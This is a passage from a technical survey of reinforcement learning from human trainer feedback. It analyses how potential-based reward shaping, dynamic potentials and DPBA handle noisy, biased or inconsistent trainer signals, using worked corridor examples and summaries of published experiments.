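- 80 and 60: 0.48 + 0.08 = 56 per cent

The agent can calculate the three accuracies from these three rates, with one ambiguity. Trainers who are right 10, 20 and 40 per cent of the time would agree as often as trainers who are right 90, 80 and 60 per cent of the time, so the agent must assume that most trainers do better than chance.

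*Active Query Selection for Crowd-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) traces the general method to a 1979 model by Dawid and Skene. The model starts with a guess at the correct answers, such as the majority view, and estimates each person's error rate against that guess. It then uses those rates to improve the guess, and repeats the two steps until the estimates settle.

Two recent systems bring this idea to live training. *Reinforcement Learning with Feedback from Multiple Humans with Diverse Skills* (2021) estimates each trainer's reliability as feedback arrives from a pool that may include non-experts and people who comment only rarely. Whoever runs the system can also use the estimates to see which trainers to trust. *Multi-trainer Interactive Reinforcement Learning System* (2022) has trainers report only whether an action was good or bad, to limit their effort. It keeps an estimate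 of how likely each trainer's report is to be correct and merges the reports into one reward.

A trainer's reliability is harder to estimate in live training than when people label a fixed set of pictures. Trainers who work at different times rarely comment on the same action in the same state, so there may be too little overlap to measure their agreement. Pref-GUIDE avoids this problem by using a model of each trainer, which can judge clips that the trainer never saw. Reliability also changes within a session. If an agent rates a trainer as accurate in the first ten minutes, it will keep giving that trainer's feedback the same weight after the trainer tires, unless it discounts older evidence, which makes the estimate noisier.

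### Error or a difference in aims

All these methods assume that every action has one correct judgement and that a trainer who departs from it is wrong. Suppose nine trainers want a delivery robot to take the fastest route and a tenth wants it to keep well away from furniture. Where the two aims conflict, the tenth trainer might agree with the consensus only 30 per cent of the time, which gives that trainer's feedback a weight of −0.85. The agent would then treat the tenth trainer's disapproval of a near miss as a reason to pass even closer.

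Trainers sometimes appear to disagree only because they use the keys differently. The two corridor trainers described earlier gave opposite signals for the same step, although both wanted the agent to reach the goal. Comparing each person's signals only with that person's other signals removes most of this difference, because it no longer matters where each person draws the line between "good" and "bad".

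Asking a trainer to judge the same clip twice helps to separate random errors from real differences between trainers. If a trainer presses the wrong key 10 per cent of the time, the two judgements will agree with probability 0.9² + 0.1² = 82 per cent. Two such trainers with the same standard should also agree with each other 82 per cent of the time. If each trainer's own judgements agree at that rate but the two trainers agree with each other only half the time, random errors cannot explain the difference. The repeats should be close together in time, so that a change in the trainer's standard is not mistaken for random error.

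This test does not distinguish a consistent mistake from a different aim. A trainer whose screen has glare in one corner makes the same mistake every time, and so looks as consistent as someone who wants a different result. To find out which it is, the designer has to ask the trainer or show both trainers the outcome. If they still disagree after seeing the whole route and its result, they probably want different things.

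An agent can model disagreement between trainers instead of averaging their feedback. *Active Query Selection for Crowd-Based Reinforcement Learning* cites work by Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell on learning a distribution of preferences and looking for hidden contexts, which are unrecorded circumstances that influence people's answers. The agent could tell from a wide spread of scores that people are divided, whereas an average near zero could mean either that they are divided or that nobody cares.

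If the task has an environment reward, the agent can use it to settle some of these disputes. When two trainers disagree about which route reaches the goal sooner, at least one is wrong, and the agent can eventually learn which. A TAMER agent has no environment reward, so its designer has to decide whose wishes count. Cobot's designers chose to count each user's preferences only while that user was in the room.

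## Does turning the feedback into a fixed potential contain its errors?

The simplest case to analyse is when the trainer has finished giving feedback. The agent's model of the trainer, Ĥ, is fixed, along with any faults it picked up from late, mistaken or inconsistent presses. The designer turns Ĥ into a potential, and the agent then learns the task from the environment reward plus the shaping reward.

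### An error that every action shares

Write the potential as Φ(s) + e(s), where Φ(s) is what a faultless trainer would have produced and e(s) is the error in state s. The error adds a term to the shaping reward for each step from s to s′:

γe(s′) − e(s)

This term has the same form as the shaping reward, so it cancels along a path in the same way. If terminal states have zero potential, only −e(s) remains, for the state where the path begins. The shaped value of every action in s is therefore

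Q′(s, a) = Q(s, a) − Φ(s) − e(s)

Suppose the model's potential for cell 2 of the corridor is 5 too high. With the correct potential of 0.9, stepping right has a shaped value of 0 and stepping left has one of −0.17. The error lowers both values by 5, to −5 and −5.17, so right is still better by 0.17. That difference would be the same for an error of any size or sign.

Adding Ĥ directly to the reward gives no such protection. Suppose the model overrates every step by 0.1 and γ is 0.99. An agent that keeps moving forever collects an extra

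0.1 / (1 − 0.99) = 10

Stepping into the goal from cell 3 earns 1.1 and ends the episode, so the best policy is now to pace back and forth. If the designer instead adds 0.1 to the potential of every cell, each step between cells earns −0.001 and the step into the goal earns 1 − 0.1 = 0.9. Pacing forever earns −0.1 in total, so finishing still beats pacing by 1, the value of the goal.

When γ = 1, the rewards from a potential sum to zero around any loop. A step from cell 1 to cell 2 gives Φ(2) − Φ(1), and the step back gives Φ(1) − Φ(2). The potential therefore cannot create the positive circuits that trapped far-sighted agents. With γ below 1, a loop can give a small positive reward if the potentials are negative. With a potential of −1 in every cell and γ = 0.99, each step between cells gives 0.01. The discounted total never exceeds 1, and the agent would receive the same 1 immediately by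 ending the episode.

In 2026 experiments with simulated robot arms, Müller and Kudenko compared adding a learned model's output to the environment reward with using it as a potential. They trained the model on a vision-language model's judgements about which of two images was closer to the goal. Adding the output to the reward helped in two of five tasks and interfered with learning in the other three. When they used it as a potential, agents learned faster than with the environment reward alone in all five. In two further tasks the judgements were no better than chance, and only the agents with the output added to their reward did worse than unshaped agents.

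Müller and Kudenko also replaced the vision-language model with a program that took the correct labels and reversed a fixed share of them. The agents learned to open a door even when every label was reversed. Agents trained on mostly wrong labels tended to start more slowly than unshaped agents, but the paper reports faster learning when at least 60 per cent of the labels were correct. These experiments are not a pure test of a frozen trainer model, because no people gave feedback and the potential was updated during training.

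### Does inconsistent feedback break the condition?

*Policy Shaping*, by Griffith, Subramanian and colleagues, states that human feedback may violate the requirement that shaping be potential-based, because the feedback can be infrequent or inconsistent with the optimal policy. If this were true of all uses of feedback, no potential built from a real trainer's feedback could keep the guarantee.

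The statement is correct for feedback added directly to the reward. Suppose a trainer gives +0.5 for a step from cell 1 to cell 2 and −0.5 for the step back. With γ = 1, the rewards around the loop sum to zero. If the trainer misses one in four of the −0.5 signals, each loop yields 0.125 on average, and an agent can repeat it indefinitely. Even if the trainer never misses a signal, the loop still yields a net reward when praise outweighs disapproval.

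When an agent stores feedback as a fixed potential function, it first reduces all the trainer's presses, however few or contradictory, to one number per state, then takes differences between those numbers. Missing and contradictory presses make the numbers less accurate, but the differences still cancel.

The method that Griffith and colleagues call reward shaping keeps a table of past feedback but adds the entries themselves to the reward, rather than the differences between them. Their objection therefore applies to the method they tested, which could send the agent into endless loops in one of their games.

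### What a wrong potential costs in time

Because a fixed potential acts as the agent's first guess, as Wiewiora proved, the agent has to correct any error in it by experience.

Suppose the three cells of the corridor should have potentials of 0.81, 0.9 and 1, but the model's output for cell 3 is too low by 2, at −1. With γ = 0.9, the step from cell 2 into cell 3 gives a shaping reward of 0.9 × (−1) − 0.9 = −1.8. If all estimates start at zero and the step size is 0.5, one try of "right" in cell 2 lowers its estimate to −0.9, while one try of "left" lowers its estimate only to −0.09. The agent recovers the loss one step later, when entering the goal gives a reward of 1 − (−1) = 2, but it must repeat the trip several times before the estimate for "right" in cell 2 reflects this gain. After four trips that estimate is still −0.45, although the correct shaped value is 0. An agent that usually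 takes the action with the highest estimate will seldom make those trips.

Even an error that is the same in every state can harm learning. In *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, Müller and Kudenko (2025) gave agents a potential that accurately guided them to the far corner of a 25-by-25 grid, then shifted it up or down by a constant. The shift did not change which states the potential favoured. When only the goal gave a reward, agents found the best route within 250,000 steps only if the shift exactly cancelled their starting action values. A mismatch of 1, equal to the reward for the goal, was enough to stop them from finding it in that time.

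Trainers can easily produce such a shift. One who praises nearly everything raises the whole potential, and one who mostly disapproves lowers it. Because terminal states must stay at zero, the shift also changes how attractive it looks to end the episode. Müller and Kudenko's other two tasks, in which deep-learning agents used γ = 0.99, show both sides of this:

- In a pole-balancing task, any downward shift left the agents hardly able to balance the pole. Lowering the potential by 100 makes dropping the pole earn about 100 at once. Balancing would earn more in the long run, but the agent has not learned that yet.
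- In Mountain Car, where ending the episode is the aim, lowering the potential by 100 produced the best agents. The only other setting that solved the task reliably was no shift at all.

Trainers usually give mostly positive feedback, which therefore makes reaching a goal look less attractive at first. If the feedback is mostly negative, any ending looks attractive. Müller and Kudenko point out that the last state before a time limit cuts off an episode also counts as terminal and needs zero potential. In a version of the grid task with large negative potentials, agents earned a large reward when time ran out, and some kept returning to a square where an earlier episode had ended that way.

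How much harm an error does also depends on how the agent explores. *Automatic Reward Shaping from Confounded Offline Data* (2025) cites a related result for agents that take the best-looking action except for occasional random choices. Their learning speed depends on how optimistic their starting values are compared with the potential.

### Noise in the step-by-step reward

The agent never sees the potential itself, only differences between neighbouring states. If the errors in two neighbouring states are independent and each has a standard deviation of σ, the error in the shaping reward has a standard deviation of

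σ√(1 + γ²)

This is about 1.4σ when γ is close to 1. The increase matters because neighbouring states usually have similar potentials. On the 25-by-25 grid, the shortest route takes 48 steps, so a potential that rises evenly from 0 to 1 increases by only about 0.02 per step. With σ = 0.1, the error in each shaping reward is typically 0.14, seven times the signal. Leaving discounting aside, about 44 per cent of steps towards the goal would earn a negative shaping reward.

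These errors do not add up over a path, because the total error depends only on the first and last states. After ten steps it is still about 0.14. Ten independent errors, each the size of a single state's error, would total about 0.32 if added directly to the reward. The errors also stay the same on every visit, so the agent cannot average them away by repeating a step. It has to learn what happens further along the path.

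A model that generalises gives a smoother potential. If the errors in neighbouring states are correlated at 0.9, the error in the shaping reward falls from 1.4σ to about 0.45σ. Generalisation spreads a trainer's mistake to states where the trainer made none, but in a potential, a mistake spread this way does less harm than the same mistake confined to one state.

Discounting can give a step the wrong sign even when the potential is accurate. As Müller and Kudenko show, a step that raises a positive potential earns a positive shaping reward only if the increase is greater than

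(1 − γ)Φ(s) / γ

On the grid, with γ = 0.95 and a potential that rises evenly towards the goal, steps towards the goal earn a negative shaping reward once the potential passes about 0.4. If a generous trainer adds 1 to every state's potential, these steps earn a negative shaping reward from the start. Steps away from the goal still earn less, so the agent can learn which direction is better, but only after trying both.

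### Averaging over uncertain labels

An agent can also allow for doubt about a label when it calculates the potential. Parac, Nodari and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments*, do this with unreliable sensors in place of a trainer. In one of their tasks, the agent must collect coffee and take it to an office. It tracks its progress with a reward machine, a diagram of the stages of a task and the events that lead from one to the next. Because its sensors may be wrong, the agent keeps a probability P(u) for each stage u and averages the potentials of the stages:

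Φ̃ = Σ P(u)Φ(u)

In their worked example, "not started" and "has coffee" both have a potential of 3, and "finished" has a potential of 4. Suppose the agent is first certain it has not started, then thinks "has coffee" and "finished" are equally likely. With γ = 0.9, it earns 0.9 × 3.5 − 3 = 0.15. If it had become certain it had finished, it would have earned 0.6. The agent earns a smaller reward when the label is uncertain, so a single doubtful reading affects it less.

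The averaged potential still cancels along a path if the agent treats the probabilities as part of its state, as this agent does. In the coffee task, agents with and without the shaping reached similar final performance, but those with it learned faster and earned slightly more reward, as expected if the potential affects learning speed but not the objective.

The method handles repeated errors poorly. If the agent stands still on the coffee square and its sensor repeatedly reports coffee with 65 per cent confidence, the probability of having coffee rises from 65 to 88 and then 96 per cent, although the agent has learned nothing new. If having coffee raised the potential by 1, the agent would earn about 0.3 in shaping reward for standing still. A trainer model has the same problem if it counts several quick presses about one action as independent judgements.

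A potential that ends at zero would cancel that gain at the end of the episode. Parac and colleagues give the finished stage the highest potential, which leaves a bonus for ending there. Their agent also stops once it assigns at least 50 per cent probability to the final stages, so it could sometimes receive the bonus without finishing.

### From scores for actions to a potential

A trainer model scores actions, so the designer has to convert its scores into a potential. One obvious choice is to use the score itself as a potential over states and actions, Φ(s, a) = Ĥ(s, a). The shaping reward then measures how the praise changes from one action to the next. Suppose the model scores the three steps right in the corridor at 0.8, 1.0 and 0.4, and γ is 0.9:

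| Step | Score | Shaping reward |
|---|---|---|
| Cell 1 to cell 2 | 0.8 | 0.9 × 1.0 − 0.8 = +0.10 |
| Cell 2 to cell 3 | 1.0 | 0.9 × 0.4 − 1.0 = −0.64 |
| Cell 3 to the goal | 0.4 | 0 − 0.4 = −0.40 |

The trainer approved of all three steps, but two of them earn a negative reward. Even praise of constant strength produces a small penalty at every step when γ is below 1. The shaping reward would match the trainer's scores only if the differences in potential equaled those scores, and finding such a potential takes a separate calculation.

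The agent can undo this distortion by adding the potential back when it chooses an action, as Wiewiora and colleagues' method for state-action potentials requires. This also cancels errors in the potential, even if they differ between actions in the same state. For example, if the model overrates "right" in cell 2 by 0.3, the shaped value of "right" is 0.3 too low. That error is larger than the true lead of 0.17 that "right" has over "left", so it could make the agent choose the wrong action if the potential isn't added back.

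The agent must add back the same flawed potential that it used in the reward. If the designer later corrects the model and adds back the corrected potential, the old error stays in the learned values.

Adding the potential back also makes it equivalent to a set of starting values. Write A(s, a) for the sum Q′(s, a) + Φ(s, a), which the agent uses to choose. The bracket in the SARSA update becomes

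r + γA(s′, a′) − A(s, a)

This is the ordinary update for a learner without shaping whose initial values were higher by Φ(s, a). If the agent stores a separate value for each state and action, experience therefore gradually replaces mistaken advice, at a rate that depends on how often the agent tries the actions concerned.

The other obvious conversion avoids adding anything back by giving each state the score of its best action:

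φ(s) = max over a of Ĥ(s, a)

This is a potential over states, so errors in it shift all actions equally. But it also omits which action the trainer prefers. A faultless trainer who scores every step right at +1 and every step left at −1 produces a potential of 1 in all three cells. With γ = 0.9, steps in either direction between cells then earn −0.1, so the agent learns nothing from the trainer about which way to go. The step into the goal loses 1, which cancels the goal's reward.

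Taking the maximum also treats praise and disapproval differently. An untried action usually scores 0, so if the trainer has disapproved of two of three actions in a state and never seen the third, the potential is 0, the same as for a state with no feedback. But one mistaken "good" can raise the state's potential. Random errors tend to raise the maximum even when they average zero for each action. With three equally good actions and independent, normally distributed errors of standard deviation σ, the maximum is too high by about 0.85σ on average.

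### Eight ways to use one trainer model

Knox and Stone tested this conversion in 2010 alongside seven other ways of combining a frozen trainer model with SARSA(λ), which is SARSA with eligibility traces. They used Mountain Car, where the reward is −1 for each step before the goal. From the 19 people who had trained agents on it, they took two models, one near the middle by performance and the other the best. They ran each combination at least 30 times, for 500 episodes each time.

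Knox and Stone also tried two sets of starting action values. The optimistic set started at 0, which is better than any policy can achieve in this task, and the pessimistic set at about −120, slightly worse than a good policy achieves. SARSA(λ) alone did better with the optimistic set, so they used that version as the baseline. The combinations almost always did better with the pessimistic set, and the table gives their total reward with that set.

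| Use of the trainer model | Total reward compared with SARSA(λ) alone |
|---|---|
| 1. Add weighted Ĥ to the environment reward | Better |
| 2. Give Ĥ to the learner as an extra feature | Worse |
| 3. Train the starting action values to match Ĥ | Not consistently better |
| 4. Add a fixed multiple of Ĥ to the action values | Better |
| 5. Offer the model's favourite action as an extra action | Better with the best model, much worse with the typical one |
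| 6. Add weighted Ĥ only when choosing an action (action biasing) | Best |
| 7. Let Ĥ choose the action with some probability (control sharing) | Second best |
| 8. Use the maximum of Ĥ as a potential | Small gain with the best model, least influence overall |

The combinations probably did worse with optimistic values because those values can only fall. When the trainer model steers the agent towards an action, the agent tries that action and lowers its value, so the actions the trainer disliked look better by comparison.

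Several methods performed better after 500 episodes than SARSA(λ) alone did after 1,000. Over the whole run, only action biasing and control sharing earned more reward than a TAMER agent using the best trainer's model, and that agent performed well from the first episode.

Knox and Stone attribute the "impotence" of the potential to the feedback, which they suggest mostly compares actions within a state and hardly compares states at all. They add that the trainers may have adapted their feedback to TAMER, which doesn't use comparisons between states. The corridor calculation supports the first explanation, since taking the maximum can remove everything useful from a perfect model. The result is therefore evidence against this particular conversion more than against potentials in general.

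With the typical model, the potential did little harm, whereas offering the model's top-ranked action as an extra action did more. This is consistent with the potential limiting the harm from the model's errors, but a potential that hardly affected the agent would also do little harm.

The test also covers only one task and one learning algorithm, and for each method that needed a constant, Knox and Stone report only the best of the four to six values they tried. They tuned the learner's other settings for SARSA(λ) alone and used the same values for every combination. Their formula for the potential uses φ(s′) − φ(s), without the discount factor γ, so the guarantee applies only if the agent's discount factor was 1, and that factor was one of the settings they tuned. They also note that Mountain Car violates an assumption of the invariance theorem, because some policies never reach the goal.

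### A closer relative of the potential

In 2012, Knox and Stone retested the four most successful methods: adding Ĥ to the reward, adding it to the action values (which they now called Q augmentation), action biasing and control sharing. This left out the potential based on the maximum. But Q augmentation is nearly the same as a state-action potential, because it adds Ĥ to the action values both when choosing an action and when updating. Knox and Stone note that the two are equivalent if Ĥ is the potential, states and actions are finite in number, and the policy depends only on differences between action values. Their tasks had continuous states, so the equivalence was only approximate.

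They repeated the Mountain Car experiment with both trainer models and added the pole-balancing task, for which one of them had trained the model. To succeed fully, a method had to beat both SARSA(λ) alone and the trainer model alone, over the whole run and at its end.

| Method | Mountain Car | Pole balancing |
|---|---|---|
| Action biasing | Full success | Full success |
| Control sharing | Full success | Full success |
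| Q augmentation | Partial success | Full success, but significantly worse than the two above |
| Adding Ĥ to the reward | Partial success | No significant effect |

The first experiment did not show how hard it is to choose the weight given to Ĥ, so Knox and Stone also tested each method over a range of weights. They looked at how much a poor choice could hurt performance, how wide the useful range was, and whether the same weights worked in both tasks. The methods ranked the same as before, with no clear winner between action biasing and control sharing.

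Knox and Stone conclude that Ĥ, the trainer model, helps more the more directly it affects the choice of action, and does worse the more it affects the updates. Q augmentation and action biasing are the most useful pair to compare, because at a given weight they add the same amount to each action value when the agent chooses. An agent using action biasing learns the task's ordinary action values, while one using Q augmentation has to learn those values minus the weighted trainer model, including every error in that model.

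Knox and Stone also scheduled the weight differently, reducing it after every episode for the other three methods but keeping it constant for Q augmentation. The constant weight would not matter in the long run if the learner stored a separate value for each state and action, because the learned values would eventually offset the trainer model exactly. But their learner used a limited set of smooth features, which may not be able to reproduce the trainer model's errors closely enough to cancel them.

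## What happens when the potential is learned while the trainer is still giving feedback?

A frozen trainer model is simple to analyse, but the agent can't use the feedback until the trainer has finished. If the trainer is still giving feedback, each press changes the model, and therefore the potential, while the agent is collecting shaping rewards that depend on that potential. The timing of each change then matters as well as the potential's value.

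### Why a moving potential can still cancel

Devlin and Kudenko (2012), in *Dynamic Potential-Based Reward Shaping*, extended the guarantee to potentials that change during learning. They define the shaping reward as

F = γΦ(s′, t′) − Φ(s, t)

where t is the time at which the agent arrived in s, and t′ the time at which it arrived in s′. When the agent enters s′, it receives γΦ(s′, t′). When it leaves one step later, it pays back Φ(s′, t′), which the extra step of discounting reduces to the same amount. The potential of s′ may have changed in between, but the two amounts still cancel because the agent pays back the number it received. As with a fixed potential, the shaped value of an action is the ordinary value minus one number for the state:

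Q′(s, a) = Q(s, a) − Φ(s, t)

Shaping subtracts the potential a state had when the agent arrived, before it chose an action, so every action in that state loses the same amount. Terminal states still need zero potential, and the potentials must stay within fixed bounds.

An agent can converge even if the potential never settles, contrary to a published view that its shaping reward must converge first. Devlin and Kudenko tested this in a maze whose shortest route takes 41 steps. Each step carried a penalty of 1, and reaching the goal earned a reward of 100. Whenever the agent entered a cell, the program drew a new random potential between 0 and 50 for that cell, so the shaping reward was usually much larger than the step penalty. In a second version, the random potential ranged from 0 up to the cell's distance from the goal, which tended to draw the agent away from the goal. Over 100 repeats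 of 1,000 episodes, the agents learned the 41-step route in both versions, though more slowly than agents without shaping.

These potentials were more erratic than anything a trainer is likely to produce, but in one respect they were easier to learn from, because the range for each cell stayed the same and the errors averaged out over many visits. A trainer's standard can drift in one direction for a whole session, and averaging does not remove the errors this causes.

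### A press that arrives between two steps

The cancellation depends on a detail that a programmer can easily get wrong. Suppose γ is 1 and a state has a potential of 0.2 when the agent arrives. While the agent is there, the trainer presses "good" for the step that led there, which raises the state's potential to 0.7. The agent then moves on.

| | Received on arrival | Paid back on leaving | Net effect of the visit |
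|---|---|---|---|
| Program keeps the arrival value | +0.2 | −0.2 | 0 |
| Program looks the potential up again | +0.2 | −0.7 | −0.5 |

In the second case, the agent has lost 0.5 for entering a state that the trainer praised. If the trainer had pressed "bad" and lowered the potential to −0.3, the agent would have gained 0.5 for entering a state the trainer disliked. The leftover always has the opposite sign to the change in the potential, so this mistake reverses the trainer's feedback.

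A single leftover does little lasting harm, but it can recur. Suppose the trainer disapproves every time the agent visits a state, lowering the state's potential by 0.5 while the agent is there. Suppose also that the program treats silence as neutral, so the potential recovers between visits. The agent then gains 0.5 on each visit and can return any number of times, so the trainer's disapproval has created a positive circuit.

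Fast agents can have this problem too, even though they have usually left a state before the press about it arrives. If the trainer model generalises, a press about an earlier state also changes the potential of similar states, including the one the agent is in now, so almost every press can cause a mismatch.

The simplest remedy is to store the potential when the agent enters a state and subtract that stored value when it leaves. The new value of 0.7 then first counts when the agent next enters the state, so a press never changes the shaping reward for the visit during which it arrives. A designer could also update the potential only between episodes, when no potential remains to be subtracted, but this would further delay the feedback's effect.

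Deep-learning agents face the same problem because they store past steps and train on them repeatedly. Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, distinguishes two ways of updating this record. The terms no longer cancel if the program recalculates the potential of the state the agent entered but keeps the old potential of the state it left. They cancel, as they would for a fixed potential, if the program recalculates both with the same current potential. The agent is then solving a series of slightly different shaped tasks, all with the same optimal policies, and has to readjust its values at each change.

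### Values learned under an old potential

Even with correct bookkeeping, the agent's stored values can go out of date. Each value includes the potential as it was when the agent last tried that action, and the agent may have tried different actions at different times.

Suppose two routes lead from a junction to the goal, a short one worth 0.90 and a long one worth 0.73. The agent learned the short route's value when the junction's potential was 0.5, so it stored 0.90 − 0.5 = 0.40. The trainer then became stricter, and the potential fell to 0.2. When the agent next tried the long route, it stored 0.73 − 0.2 = 0.53, so it now prefers that route. The long route reaches the goal every time and gives no sign that the preference is wrong, so the agent can find out only by trying the short route again. With a step size of 0.5, one try raises the short route's stored value to 0.55, which is enough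 to correct the preference. With a step size of 0.05, the correction takes twelve tries.

If the potential rises, the error usually corrects itself. Neglected actions then look better than they are, so the agent tries them again and updates their values. A falling potential is more troublesome because it makes neglected actions look worse. A trainer whose standards rise as the agent improves produces a falling potential.

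Devlin and Kudenko's proof allows for these temporary errors, since they disappear if the agent keeps trying every action. But they mean that a changing potential, unlike a fixed one, doesn't work like a first guess. Devlin and Kudenko prove that no set of starting values can reproduce its effect, because the agent would have to know the changes in advance. Experience therefore doesn't permanently remove the trainer's errors, as it does with a fixed potential, since each change in the potential can introduce new errors.

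Bahrpeyma adds that, strictly speaking, the guarantee applies only to a task whose states include everything the potential depends on. If the potential follows a timetable, adding the time to the state is enough. A live trainer model depends on all the presses so far, and those presses depend on what the agent did. An agent that observes only its position gets different rewards for the same step at different times and cannot tell why.

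Bahrpeyma describes a 2025 result by Lidayan and colleagues on potentials that depend on the agent's whole history. If such a potential is bounded and only increases during training, the agent's policy eventually gets arbitrarily close to optimal. Trainers with rising standards would break this condition too.

### Learning a potential that pays out the advice

So far the potential has been defined over states. To pass on a trainer's feedback on actions without distorting it, a designer needs a potential defined over actions whose differences, rather than values, equal the trainer's scores.

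Harutyunyan, Devlin and colleagues (2015), in *Expressing Arbitrary Reward Functions as Potential-Based Advice*, found a way to learn one. Write R†(s, a) for the advice, which can be any reward function. They want

γΦ(s′, a′) − Φ(s, a) = R†(s, a)

Rearranging gives

Φ(s, a) = −R†(s, a) + γΦ(s′, a′)

This is the usual equation for an action value, with −R† in place of the reward. The agent can therefore learn Φ by running a second copy of SARSA on the advice with its sign reversed. It uses the latest estimates of Φ as its potential while it learns the task. Harutyunyan and colleagues' method is called dynamic potential-based advice (DPBA).

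In the corridor, suppose the advice is +1 for every step right, γ is 0.9, and the agent always walks straight to the goal. Once Φ has settled, it has these values:

| Step | Φ(s, right) | Shaping reward |
|---|---|---|
| Cell 1 to cell 2 | −2.71 | 0.9 × (−1.90) + 2.71 = +1 |
| Cell 2 to cell 3 | −1.90 | 0.9 × (−1.00) + 1.90 = +1 |
| Cell 3 to the goal | −1.00 | 0 + 1.00 = +1 |

The potential of each step is minus the discounted total of the advice still to come, so each step to the right earns a shaping reward equal to the advice. If the outcome of an action or the agent's next choice is random, the shaping reward equals the advice only on average.

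Harutyunyan and colleagues tested this on a 20-by-20 grid with the goal in the far corner and advice of +1 for every move right or down. When the program added the advice directly to the reward, the agent found a loop and took longer and longer to reach the goal. The DPBA agent learned faster than one without advice. They then used a pole-balancing task in which the advice was a small reward for pushing the cart the way the pole was leaning. An episode ended successfully after 10,000 steps. The table shows the average length of the last ten of 100 episodes, over 50 runs.

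| Use of the knowledge | Best discount factor | Steps with that factor | Steps with γ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.8 | 5,115 | 5,115 |
| Advice added to the reward | 0.99 | 9,511 | 6,357 |
| Advice used directly as the potential | 0.99 | 8,618 | 80 |
| Fixed potential based on the pole's angle | 0.99 | 9,860 | 3,745 |
| DPBA | 0.4 | 9,982 | 8,662 |

DPBA did best in both columns. When the discount factors were tuned, it finished only slightly ahead of the fixed potential, but it learned to balance the pole sooner. The fixed potential also required the exact angle, which a person watching could not easily supply.

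The advice in these tests came from a program that applied one rule without mistakes. In their convergence argument, Harutyunyan and colleagues also assume that the advice function stays the same and that the agent learns the potential faster than it learns the task. They left inconsistent human advice for later work and expected convergence to be harder to establish in that case.

### How a small error grows

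Adding up future advice also adds up future errors. Suppose a generous trainer scores every step too high by ε. If E is the resulting error in the potential, the equation for Φ gives

E = −ε + γE

and therefore E = −ε/(1 − γ). With ε = 0.1, the potential is wrong by 1 when γ is 0.9 and by 10 when γ is 0.99. If only n steps remain in the episode, the sum stops early and the error is ε(1 − γⁿ)/(1 − γ), or 0.27 at the start of the three-step corridor with γ = 0.9.

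The shaping reward contains the difference γE − E, which equals ε. An agent using DPBA therefore receives the full error of 0.1 on every step, just as it would if the program added the trainer's scores to the reward. With a fixed potential that was 0.1 too high everywhere, the agent in the earlier example lost only 0.001 per step. DPBA lacks that protection because it is designed to give the agent the full value of the advice as reward.

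This may be one reason why DPBA did best with a discount factor of 0.4, which multiplies a constant error by only 1.7, compared with 5 at γ = 0.8 and 100 at γ = 0.99. Harutyunyan and colleagues give the related explanation that a small γ makes the potential settle sooner, and that looking far ahead matters less when the shaping reward already gives useful guidance at each step. In a task with a distant goal and less helpful advice, the agent would need a larger γ.

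### Two minutes of advice for Mario

In a second study, *Shaping Mario with Human Advice* (Harutyunyan, Brys and colleagues, 2015), people supplied the advice to an agent learning to play a version of Super Mario Bros. The agent earned points for collecting coins and killing enemies and lost points for being hurt or dying. It chose among 12 actions 25 times a second.

Participants watched the first five episodes at full speed and pressed a key whenever they thought Mario had done something good, but they could not signal disapproval. The agent then played another 95 episodes alone. On average, people pressed the key about 45 times, on 1.5 per cent of steps. This implies roughly 3,000 steps, or two minutes of play. The "experts" knew how the program represented the game to the agent. The non-experts did not, and some of them did not know Mario either. Each score is the average of 21 runs,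 with its standard error.

| Advice | Points in the first five episodes | Points over the whole run |
|---|---|---|
| None | −376 ± 51 | 470 ± 83 |
| Non-expert | 401 ± 54 | 677 ± 60 |
| Expert | 402 ± 62 | 774 ± 47 |

The effect during the advice phase is about ten times its standard error. Over the whole run, the gain is about twice its standard error with non-expert advice and three times with expert advice. So a few dozen presses from a person helped an agent with almost 85,000 features learn, even though the program made no special allowance for delay.

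An agent that makes 25 decisions a second will make 5 to 15 of them during a trainer's reaction time of 0.2 to 0.6 seconds. Harutyunyan and colleagues relied on the eligibility trace to apply the feedback to earlier steps, although a trace gives the most weight to the latest steps, which come after the behavior the trainer was judging. They treated the remaining delay as noise. A consistent delay is not random, but praise that arrives half a second late may still fall on a similar action, because Mario often repeats an action for many steps.

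The study did not compare DPBA with a credit window or with simply adding the praise to the reward, so the potential may have contributed little to the gain. It also provides little evidence about faulty feedback. The non-experts' advice may have been as good as the experts', because a person can recognise a good jump without knowing how the program represents the game. The two groups' similar results may therefore not be the sign of robustness to poor advice that Harutyunyan and colleagues take them to be. Two minutes is also too short for much fatigue or drift.

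The experiment also could not show that the potential left the best policy unchanged, because that would require misleading advice and enough training for the agent to converge.

### The missing correction

Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues (2020) ran such a test in *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice* after finding an error in the proof for DPBA. When a potential depends on actions, summing the shaping rewards leaves a term that the agent must add back. Harutyunyan and colleagues calculated the sum from the start of learning, when this term is the initial potential, Φ₀(s, a), so they concluded that an agent whose potential starts at zero has nothing to add back.

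This holds only for the first action the agent ever takes. When it chooses an action at a later time t, the sum of the rewards still ahead starts from t, and the leftover is the current potential:

Q′(s, a) = Q(s, a) − Φₜ(s, a)

A potential that starts at zero does not stay there, so an agent that ignores the leftover chooses according to the wrong values.

The corridor table shows why DPBA can fail. Once the potential has settled, the shaping reward equals the advice on average. A learner that maximises its total reward is then doing the same thing as one that has the advice added directly to its reward, and that can change the best policy. The two learners behaved differently on the 20-by-20 grid, presumably because of what happened while the potential was still changing. The advice there was also helpful, so the test was unlikely to reveal a failure.

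Behboudian and colleagues used a grid of only four cells. The goal paid 1, and an "expert" program gave +1 for every move away from the goal. The discount factor was 0.3, so the agent cared very little about the future. Even so, it should prefer to follow the advice. From a cell next to the goal, finishing earns 1, while stepping away and back forever earns

1 / (1 − 0.3²) = 1.10

Across 50 runs, DPBA failed to reach the optimal policy, and more random exploration at the start did not help. When the agent added the current potential back before choosing an action, it learned the optimal policy despite the bad advice.

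### Why the corrected version learned more slowly

Behboudian and colleagues then reversed the advice so that the expert rewarded moves towards the goal. The corrected agent still found the best policy, but took longer than an agent with no advice.

One walk through the corridor shows what goes wrong. All values start at zero, both step sizes are 0.5, and the advice is +1 for each step right. On the first walk, every potential is still zero when the agent uses it, so the shaping rewards are zero too. Meanwhile the program learns from the advice, with its sign reversed, and lowers Φ(1, right) to −0.5. When the agent next chooses in cell 1, it compares

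- right: Q′ + Φ = 0 − 0.5 = −0.5
- left: 0

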